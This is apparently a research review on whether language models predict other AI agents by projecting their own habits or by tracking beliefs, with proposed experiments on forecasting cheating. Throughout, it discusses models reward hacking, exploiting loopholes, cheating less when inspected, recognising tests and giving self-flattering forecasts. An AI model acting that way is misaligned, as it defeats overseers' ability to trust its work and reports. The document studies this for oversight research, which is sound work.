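*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) studied a different sort of self-model and points to the same conclusion. It found that three small models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves was separate from their theory-of-mind ability, both in behaviour and in internal activity. But claiming to be conscious is very different from noticing that one has missed something, and a model could predict others by projection without doing either.

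### Finding out what another agent believes

The story in Ackerman's game contains everything the model needs to work out what B believes, but an agent that meets a stranger usually has to ask what they believe. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game built around this problem.

A persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose a particular proposal out of three. Each proposal affects three things the target may care about, such as the speed of AI development, which makes nine facts. The target starts without four of these facts. If it learns a particular two of the four, it will switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns all four, it will switch to a different one. The persuader can't lie, so it has to choose which facts to reveal. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully,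 volunteers nothing, and always picks the proposal that best fits its values and the facts it has.

In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others, it had to find out by asking. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, later repeated the test with OpenAI's o3:

| Persuader | Success when it could see the target's knowledge and values | Success when it had to ask |
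|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | No better than chance |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

A persuader that revealed facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time. Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, while o3 has only learned associations between them. o3's play is consistent with this. When it had to ask, it revealed more facts than people did (5.3 per game versus 2.5) and made fewer inquiries (4.7 versus 6.1).

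But when the instructions told o1-preview that each turn it had to choose between revealing a fact and asking about the target, its success rate rose sharply to 80%, about the same as when it could see everything. This variant covered only 20 games. The model could evidently use what it learned about the target, but it had lacked the idea of asking first. Moore and colleagues count that idea as part of theory of mind, because someone who asks must already suspect that the other player knows or wants something different. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the failure to ask could also be a failure of planning.

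The human scores are also odd, because people did no better when they could see the target's knowledge and values. A lack of this information therefore can't have held most of them back. Moore and colleagues suspect that many had trouble with the instructions.

GPT-5.4 had the same strength and weakness in the hide-and-seek game, where it used an opponent's beliefs well when given them but inferred them badly. Models newer than o1-preview and o3 may have learned to ask. However, an agent doesn't have to ask when its target is a copy with the same task, because it can often infer the answers from its own knowledge and values. MindGames prevents this by giving the two players different values and facts.

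Success at persuasion is also weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people who played the target's role, o3 succeeded 51% of the time without seeing their knowledge or values, compared with 34% for human persuaders. With fewer than 50 games for each, that difference could be due to chance. Against the program, o3 had succeeded only 6% of the time, and it was no better at finding out what people believed. People may have volunteered more information than the program did, or responded to rhetoric that the program ignored. The agent that persuaded KAM1196A to keep its promise may have succeeded for similar reasons.

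### The same parts for beliefs, photographs and code

Getachew and Saparov tested whether models find questions about beliefs harder than questions about events, using stories of 100 events in which characters walk from room to room. They asked either where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, or where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room with her. Both questions have the same answer, but the models they compared, including GPT-5.4, did far worse on the first. Models could find reasoning about beliefs especially difficult, or they may only have had trouble finding the relevant event, which the second question specifies and the first doesn't. A better control would require the same search without involving anyone's beliefs.

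In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik devised a control for false-belief tests of children. Someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Like a false belief, the photograph is out of date, but the child can answer without reasoning about anyone's beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used this idea in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* to find out how a model gets false-belief questions right.

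In one of the stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. A third version uses Python code. The command `b = a.copy()` makes b a separate copy of the list a, so b keeps its old values when a changes, just as Alice keeps her false belief that the truck is on Elm Avenue. In contrast, `b = a` makes b another name for the same list, so b changes too.

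A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has several attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The main model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 heads in all. Sahin and colleagues used causal mediation to find out which of them matter:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether Alice saw the truck move.
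2. Run the model on the first prompt and save the output of one head at the last token.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace that head's output with the saved one and leave the rest alone.
4. Measure how far this shifts the model's preference between the two possible answers.
5. Do the same for every head, and average over many pairs of prompts.

If the swap changes the answer, the head carries information that the answer depends on. In some pairs of stories, Sahin and colleagues also exchanged the two streets, so that Alice would go to Elm Avenue in both. In one story she would go there because she missed the truck leaving, and in the other because she saw it arrive. Since the street name is the same, a head that has an effect in these pairs must be responding to whether her belief is out of date.

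They found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in layers 29 to 35, signals whether a belief is out of date. The other, mostly in later layers, retrieves the answer. When both the answer and the state of the belief changed, the heads' effects were almost exactly the sum of their effects when each changed alone (a correlation of 0.98).

The first group worked similarly in all three tasks. Across the 1,920 heads, the effects for beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. Sahin and colleagues then took 22 of the heads and added to their output the average difference between prompts with outdated photographs and prompts with current ones. This shifted the answers to belief questions by 23.2 points on the model's internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9 points from adding the difference between false and true beliefs. Adding the code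 difference had three quarters of the effect of adding the belief difference. Transfer from beliefs to the other tasks was weaker. The belief difference had 68% of the effect of the photograph difference on photograph questions, and only 36% of the effect of the code difference on code questions.

A sceptic about theory of mind can conclude that the model treats Alice like a camera. It stores what she last recorded, checks whether this is out of date, and retrieves the old value. People seem to use a more specialised process, since a region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. By Hu and colleagues' definitions, the model would then give the same answers as people without using the same computation.

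One could reply that a belief is a record that may be out of date, and that a model which separates Alice's record from the facts has the main ability the false-belief test is meant to detect. General-purpose parts can still track beliefs. Sahin and colleagues claim to have shown only that the parts they found are general, not that the model has no parts specialised for belief.

The second reading seems more useful for explaining how models predict cheating. A forecaster with this mechanism could work out that its target still believes an outdated notice, and it wouldn't matter that the mechanism also works for outdated photographs. But the forecaster would also have to work out what the target will do, given that belief and what it wants. The photograph task can't show how a model does this, because a camera doesn't want anything.

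The mechanism counts against plain projection, because the signal makes the model set aside the current facts. More careful projection could depend on the same signal, since a model has to select Alice's information before it can work out what it would do with that information.

The study covers just three story templates, each with a single change for a character to miss, and two models, one of which Sahin and colleagues only partly tested. They cite earlier work by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories designed to be difficult and found that GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell to 9%. It is unclear whether the same heads help with such stories.

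### Separate records for self and other

A model that predicts other agents also has to keep track of who believes what. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this in Mistral-7B, a small and now long outdated model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activity of individual attention heads to detect whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers could detect whether Noor believed it, with an accuracy of over 80%.

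They then pushed the activity of selected heads in the direction that represented "Noor believes this, but it's false". Accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. The model was evidently using this information, though the push also made it somewhat too likely to treat beliefs as false.

The "self" in the paper's title refers to a reader who knows everything in the story, whereas in Ackerman's game the model is a character who can miss things. A model might have one record of what the text says is true and others for what the characters believe, but none for itself as a character. It would then treat the last thing it read as fact and fail to account for what its character had missed, as Ackerman's models did. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

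Van Duijn and colleagues later found that models' records of other people's beliefs are fragile. These records become more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning, but they shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, while records of the all-seeing view stay fairly stable. A forecaster with this weakness would tend to fall back on its own knowledge whenever its record of the target's belief failed, which would look like projection from the outside. The balance between the two kinds of record may differ in other kinds of model, since *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many heads in a model that processes video tracked the main character's belief.

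*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how models separate belief from fact. Suppose Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. Steele and colleagues found a part of the model's activity that holds a colour but doesn't mark it as a belief or a fact. When they replaced it with the same part from another prompt, the answer about reality changed almost as readily as the answer about Anna's belief. A separate part, active when the model reads the question, selects which of the two colours to report. When the model had to infer Anna's belief from what she had seen, changing what she had seen changed the answer in 99% of cases.

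This selector isn't specific to beliefs either. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the same researchers (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) trained an intervention to control what three small models said about a hypothetical situation. The intervention also worked, somewhat less well, on beliefs, past events and paintings. They used a different method from Sahin and colleagues and mostly different models, so the agreement between the two groups is encouraging. But all these studies use human characters in very short texts, and none examined what happens inside a model when the other agent is a copy of itself, where projection would be most likely.

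In the second paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule assigning blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of the model's activity always changed the colour it reported but never who got the object. Changing another part always changed who got the object, and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, and neither test involved beliefs. If beliefs work the same way, an agent could correctly say what its neighbour believes and still act on something else, so asking agents what they expect of each other might not reveal how they will act.

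## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Psychologists who study apes have faced a similar problem for decades. An ape that correctly predicts what a person will do may understand what the person sees and wants, or may only have learned how people behave. Daniel Povinelli tested what seven chimpanzees knew about seeing. The chimpanzees begged for food from a person facing them rather than one facing away, as if they knew who could see them. But at first they begged just as often from someone blindfolded as from someone with the blindfold over her mouth.

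Povinelli (2020), in *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, explains why even a perfect score would not have shown that chimpanzees reason about what others see. A chimpanzee can't directly observe that someone sees something. It has to notice a visible cue, such as open eyes turned towards the food, then infer that the person sees the food, and then infer what the person will do. But a chimpanzee that has learned how people with open eyes usually behave can make the same prediction without inferring that the person sees anything. Extra control conditions don't help, because the animal always needs some visible cue to pass the test. Povinelli and his colleague Jennifer Vonk applied this criticism to every experiment in which an animal predicts behaviour, including their own.

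### The goggles test

*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) had already proposed an experiment to get round the problem. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles, for example a red-rimmed pair that blocks its sight and a blue-rimmed pair that it can see through. From the outside they differ only in the colour of the rims, and the chimpanzee never sees anyone else wear them. It also learns a game with two trainers and four containers. One trainer leaves while a third person hides food in one of the containers. Each trainer then points to a container, and the chimpanzee gets the food if it chooses the one indicated by the trainer who stayed.

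In the test, both trainers stay but wear goggles while the third person hides the food. A chimpanzee that understands seeing should follow the trainer in the blue-rimmed goggles. It has never seen anyone wear them, so it can't have learned to do this by watching people who did. It can't learn it during the test either, because the rewards don't depend on which trainer it follows.

*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) tried two versions with chimpanzees. In one, 25 chimpanzees experienced either a see-through or an opaque mask, then watched a person in a similar mask turn towards an object. They looked in the same direction as the person on about 60% of trials with either mask. The other version was a competition for food. A person sat behind two boxes and pulled the food away if she saw a chimpanzee reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a screen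 that the chimpanzee had seen through earlier, though it now looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side. The 18 chimpanzees chose the truly opaque box about 56% of the time, which is between 13 and 14 choices in 24 trials, compared with 12 from guessing. They had no such preference when the person left the room.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. They showed 47 apes a barrier that was either opaque or see-through up close, but both kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a video in which a man saw an object go into a box and stepped behind such a barrier. While he was there, someone moved the object to a second box and then took it away. When the man came back, apes that had found the barrier opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen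 the object, as if they expected him to search there. Apes that had seen through the barrier showed no preference.

The evidence is weak because only 30 of the apes looked at either box during the crucial six seconds, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs failed the same kind of test.

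A sceptic can also explain a clear success without assuming that the apes attribute mental states. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and objects, and applied a rule that people search for something where they last had a clear line to it. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also mention a proposal that apes keep track of where someone last encountered an object. Such a record works like a belief about location but can't represent a mistake about what the object is. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that an experiment Povinelli and Vonk proposed fails by their own standard. She would rather test whether animals look for explanations of odd behaviour. That would be a poor test for language models, which were trained on many explanations and can produce one on request.

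Another limitation of the goggles test for our purposes is that an animal can pass it by projection. The chimpanzee has to use its own experience of the goggles to work out what someone else can see. This suited Heyes, who wanted to exclude rules learned by watching others. But we also need to know whether a forecaster is projecting or attributing mental states.

Experimenters can retrain a language model, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, or change one sentence of what it has read, none of which they can do with a chimpanzee. But a model has read about far more human behaviour than any chimpanzee has seen, so it has more ready-made rules for predicting behaviour. No single experiment will rule out every such rule, but experimenters can find out which facts a forecast depends on and reject the simpler explanations one at a time.

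### Training the forecaster and the target separately

Suppose experimenters fine-tune one forecaster to cheat on 10% of some set of tasks and another to cheat on 60%. They separately train two targets to the same rates. Each forecaster sees a target's record on ten earlier tasks and estimates the probability that it will cheat on the next. If models in general cheat 35% of the time, the explanations predict these forecasts:

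| Forecaster's own rate | Target's rate | Base rate | Projection | Extrapolation or mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 60% | 35% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 35% | 60% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 35% | 60% | 60% |

Only the mismatched pairs can distinguish a forecaster that projects its own habits from one that tracks the target. A forecaster that weighs its own habits and the target's equally would forecast 35% for both mismatched pairs, as a base-rate forecaster would, but 10% and 60% for the matched pairs.

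The experiment measures how far the average forecast rises when the forecaster's own cheating rate goes up, and how far it rises when the target's does. Dividing these rises by 50 points gives b and c, respectively, in the forecast equation. The two rates are uncorrelated by design, so the estimates avoid the imprecision of comparing similar models. A perfectly rational forecaster that relied only on the target's record would still not reach c = 1, because ten tasks are a small sample. By Laplace's rule, it should forecast 17% after one cheat in ten and 58% after six, a difference of about 42 points.

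A forecaster that projects its own habits onto others but doesn't know what those habits are could be mistaken for one that uses a base rate. If the cheat-prone forecaster believes that it cheats only 10% of the time, it will forecast 10% for everyone. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models predicted their own behaviour on nine tests, covering reward hacking, lying under pressure and other conduct. When the models had only a description of each situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (average correlation 0.04). Experimenters should therefore ask each forecaster what it would do itself, and compare its forecasts for others with both that answer and its real behaviour.

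The main problem is the retraining, because documents about cheating AI systems could teach a forecaster both to cheat and to expect cheating. Training it on examples of cheating, without any commentary about AI, should reduce this problem. As a check, researchers could train a third forecaster on the documents, then train it further to keep its own cheating at 10%. If its forecasts of cheating rose as much as those of the cheat-prone forecaster, the documents would be enough to explain the rise.

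An experiment on negotiation comes close to this design. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each model had a private table of how many points each issue was worth to it. They then gave the transcripts to a model that had not taken part, gave it its own points table, and asked which issue mattered most to one of the negotiators. This outside model was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, but only 51.6% when its table was the opposite. The transcripts were the same in both cases, so the model's own assigned interests were affecting its answers.

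This looks like projection, but the reader's interests were given as a table of numbers in its prompt, and it may have used those numbers only because they were there. Presenting the same table as a stranger's interests would test this. Training a tendency into the weights, as in the two-by-two design, avoids the problem because the prompt contains nothing to copy. The experiment also measured preferences rather than cheating, and a single model answered all the questions.

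### Changing only what the target believes

The two-by-two design can't separate extrapolation from mental-state attribution, because forecasts would follow the target's record under either explanation. To separate them, experimenters have to keep the record fixed and change what the target believes. Suppose a target cheated on six of its last ten tasks. Its next task has a loophole, and nobody will inspect the work. The forecaster knows both facts and reads a log of what the target has seen so far. The forecaster itself cheats on 10% of such tasks.

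| What the target believes | Base rate | Projection | Extrapolation | Mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a loophole and no inspection | 35% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| There is no loophole | 35% | 10% | 60% | Near 0% |
| There is a loophole, but a person will inspect the work | 35% | 10% | 60% | Below 60% if it cares about being caught |

This experiment measures how much the forecast changes from one row to the next. The experimenters also have to run the target in each condition to measure how often it actually cheats, because it might find the loophole on its own.

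Controlling whether an agent has information about the loophole is the simpler manipulation, because no agent can use a loophole without that information. The effect of an expected inspection varies by agent. For example, the prospect of an audit in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks cut Kimi K3's cheating by 52 points, but DeepSeek's by only 4.

That difference could help test for the more careful kind of projection, in which the forecaster imagines having read what the target has read. A forecaster that did this would pass the loophole test. But if DeepSeek predicted Kimi in this way, it would expect an audit to make almost no difference to Kimi's cheating. It could do better by recognising that Kimi cares about being caught, if the log contained evidence of this. The evidence could be a remark in Kimi's reasoning, but not earlier tasks on which an audit had stopped Kimi from cheating, because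 DeepSeek could extrapolate from those.

A notice about inspections in the log might lower the forecast of cheating just because it mentions inspections. To control for this, experimenters can include the same notice in every log and change only who opened it, or have the target open it and later read a correction. If the predictor is tracking the target's beliefs, its forecast should fall only when the target still believes the notice.

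Even then, the forecaster may be applying a rule about agents that read notices, which is Povinelli's objection. A version of the goggles test would make this explanation less likely. The forecaster first works with two file viewers that have meaningless names and discovers that one silently leaves out the end of every file. It then reads a log in which the target uses one of these viewers to open a file whose last line describes the loophole. The forecaster can't have learned from training text what an agent using that viewer will miss, so it has to apply its own experience to the target.

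Experimenters can also vary why the target doesn't know something. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes the same dispute about ravens and points to a proposal by Andrew Whiten that would help here. Suppose that the target can miss a fact in four ways (a faulty viewer, a deleted message, a late arrival or an outdated notice), and that the forecaster makes three kinds of prediction about the target. Separate rules would require 12 links, one from each cause to each prediction. If every cause instead feeds into a single internal record that the target doesn't know the fact, and every prediction draws on that record, seven links are enough. A forecaster that correctly handled new combinations of cause and prediction without practice would probably have such a record. In a language model, researchers could also look for the record directly, as Sahin and colleagues did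 for outdated beliefs.

Li and colleagues took a related measurement in their negotiation study, asking each negotiator what its partner believed about the negotiator's own top priority. The answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time. That belief was correct only 51.2% of the time, so a negotiator that assumed its partner knew the truth would have matched less often. This seems to show that the negotiators kept track of mistaken beliefs. However, the same model answered for both sides after reading the same transcript. If it misread a negotiator's priority when answering as the partner, it could easily make the same mistake when asked what the partner believed. Repeating the test with a different model on each side would show how much of the match came from using the same model for both.

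### Swapping the label and keeping the behaviour

A forecaster may rely more on a target's name than on what the target does. To test this, experimenters can show the forecaster the same log twice, attributing it once to a copy of the forecaster and once to another company's model. They can then keep the name the same and substitute the log of an agent that behaves differently. They would measure how much the forecast changes in each case.

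If the forecaster cheats on 10% of tasks and projects only onto agents it takes to be like itself, it will forecast 10% for any log labeled with its own name, even if the log shows six cheats in ten tasks. A forecaster that extrapolates or attributes mental states should base its forecast on the log, whatever the name. One that uses a single base rate for all AI systems will ignore both the log and the name, but if it has a separate base rate for each well-known model, its forecast will depend on the name.

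Reputation is therefore easy to mistake for projection. Experimenters could reduce this risk by giving each model an invented name, such as Orrin, and telling the forecaster only whether that model is a copy of itself. They should also reduce the logs to a plain list of actions, since a forecaster might recognise its own writing style and disbelieve what it was told.

Along with the games in which a label changed how models played, two 2026 studies give some idea of what to expect. In Li and colleagues' negotiations, calling the partner senior or junior made no difference to how often the reader identified the partner's top priority, but it raised the reader's estimate of the lowest deal the partner would accept by about one point in 100. Blandfort and Pawar asked models either about themselves or about "capable AI agents in general". Answers to the two versions predicted the models' behaviour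 about equally well. But on tests where a high rate is harmful, the models gave rates about 15 points lower when a description of the situation was about themselves. A forecaster that reads "this agent is your copy" might lower its forecast because of the same bias in its own favour, and this could look like projection by an honest model. Repeating the test on harmless behaviour would help, because a lower forecast there wouldn't make the forecaster look better.

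### Testing every forecaster on every target

Retrained models may not behave like the ones companies release, so experimenters should also test existing models on one another. For example, six models from different families would each predict the behavior of all six, including themselves, which would give a table of errors for 36 pairs.

If models forecast by projection, the errors in that table should be about the same size in both directions for every pair, and smaller for pairs whose policies are more correlated. For example, if one model cheats 10% of the time and another 60%, and each forecasts its own rate for the other, both will be wrong by 50 points. A base-rate forecaster gives every target the same forecast, so it will do worst on the models furthest from the average. Forecasts based on extrapolation should improve as the target's record gets longer. Forecasts based on mental-state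 attribution should also improve when the forecaster learns what the target has read, even if the record stays the same length.

Similarity can also improve accuracy without projection, so the analysis needs to control for how often models in general cheat on each task. In Blandfort and Pawar's reward-hacking test, the average behaviour of the other models correlated at 0.89 with a model's own behaviour across situations. They estimate that only about 10% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. This is consistent with the large differences between models on CheatBench, because the correlation reflects which situations led to more cheating, not how much each model cheated overall. But a forecaster could do very well on such a test without knowing which model it was predicting, so the experiment should use tasks on which the models differ, such as the drawing and board-game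 tasks in CheatBench.

Blandfort and Pawar carried out part of this design. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and compared each model's predictions about itself with the behaviour of every model. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others, but the models might have answered differently if asked about one another. Only Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to predict other models' behaviour, whereas the full design would ask every model to do so. Given a model's record on other parts of a test, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted its behaviour on the rest with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 when the model predicted its own behaviour from the same record.

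### Disabling the parts behind the forecaster's own choices

If a model predicts others by working out what it would do itself, damaging the parts that produce its own choice should also damage its forecasts. Researchers could find these parts by causal mediation, the method Sahin and colleagues used to find the attention heads involved in false-belief questions. The researchers would then replace each part's output with its average over many cases, so that it no longer carries information about the current case. After checking that the model's own decision to cheat no longer responds to the situation, they would measure how much its forecasts for others change.

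A base-rate forecast or an extrapolation from the target's record should survive this, but projection should not. Mental-state attribution should survive if the forecaster reasons from general principles about agents. If the forecaster instead feeds the target's beliefs into its own decision-making, as simulation theorists think people do, then disrupting its own choices should disrupt the attribution too.

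However, a part that helps the model decide whether to cheat may simply help it understand the task. To check for this, researchers could also ask the model to forecast what a simple program will do when the prompt states the program's rule in full. The model doesn't need to project its own choices onto such a program, so if those forecasts fail too, the damage is too general to be informative. If no forecasts change, other parts may have taken over the work of the disabled ones.

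Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, ran a related experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, but strengthened tendencies instead of disabling them. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions not to be, and used the average difference in its internal activity as a direction for altruism. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it decided how to share $100 with another player raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. They also found a direction for expecting altruism from others. When they asked the model how much the other player would give, adding this direction changed its forecasts more than adding the direction for its own altruism did.

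Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own behaviour and its expectations of others partly separately. This is weak evidence against pure projection. They built the direction for expectations from material about what other agents would do, so it would probably have worked better on questions about other agents even in a model that projected. The experiment also shows only that adding a direction can change a forecast, and the model may not use that direction without the intervention.

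### Scoring the forecasts

All these experiments need a way to score probabilities, and the Brier score is a natural choice. If a target cheats 60% of the time and a forecaster gives it a 10% chance of cheating, the forecaster scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 when the target cheats and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 when it doesn't. The average over many runs is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. A forecast of 60% would average 0.24.

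In general, if the true rate is p and the forecast is f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term comes from the target's randomness, so no forecaster can remove it. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when f equals p. A forecaster therefore can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability that differs from its estimate. In the example, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0.25.

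Applied to the four pairs in the two-by-two design, the formula gives these averages:

| Forecaster | Matched pairs | Mismatched pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the target perfectly | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Always says 35% | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Projects its own rate | 0.165 | 0.415 | 0.290 |

Projection scores as well as perfect knowledge of the target on matched pairs, but across all four pairs it scores worse than giving every target the same forecast. An average score can hide how a forecaster works, so experimenters should also report the forecasts for each pair.

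A model's stated probabilities may also be inconsistent. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their confidence in each of four possible answers to a question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when they came from the user. Experimenters should therefore ask separately for the probability that the target will cheat and the probability that it won't, especially when the target is described as a copy of the forecaster.

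### Other ways to be misled

A target that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a forecaster could predict its test behaviour correctly and the result still might not carry over. The forecaster may also suspect a test and give low forecasts because it thinks they sound responsible. Or it may expect the target to recognise the test and behave well. That forecast would involve sophisticated mental-state attribution, but could be mistaken for one based on a low base rate. Experimenters could investigate this by varying whether the log includes the target's conclusion that it is in a test. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect awareness of being tested. Some of the strongest models hardly varied in their behaviour on the agent tests, possibly because they recognised the tests.

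A more capable model may predict its own family well because it predicts everything well, so differences in ability can confound comparisons between forecasters. Comparing the same forecaster across several targets avoids this problem, and so does the two-by-two design if the retraining leaves general ability unchanged. Giving a model more time to reason is not a reliable way to equalize ability. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict agents in bargaining and negotiation games from up to 16 past interactions. In a small trial with five agents per game, longer reasoning improved some of the model's forecasts but not others.

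Test items can leak into training data. A forecaster trained on reports about CheatBench could repeat the published figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating on drawing tasks without predicting anything. Newly trained targets avoid this because nobody has published anything about them, but the tasks need to be new as well. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) changed a classic puzzle so that the well-known answer no longer applied. The models in each group still agreed almost completely, but mostly on a wrong answer. In a forecasting test, such agreement would look like successful prediction if the experimenters checked only whether the forecaster and target matched.

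Finally, a forecaster may state a forecast and then ignore it. Sun and Zhang found a similar gap between words and actions when they strengthened a model's direction for forgiveness. In a game about trusting a partner that had betrayed it, the model sounded more forgiving but sent the partner less money. Training a model on good actions may not close the gap. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes two models that did worse in cooperative games after learning to imitate another system's moves.

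Experimenters can check whether a forecaster acts on its forecast by giving it a decision that depends on the forecast. Suppose it can spend points to have the target's work inspected, and loses four points for every cheat that goes unnoticed. If an inspection requires one point, it is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above 25%. At two points the threshold is 50%, and at three it is 75%. A forecaster acting on a 60% forecast should therefore spend one or two points on an inspection, but not three. If it forecasts 60% and never requests an inspection, either it isn't using its forecast or it has some other reason to avoid inspections. Offering it the same choice for a machine with a known 60% failure rate would help distinguish these two explanations.
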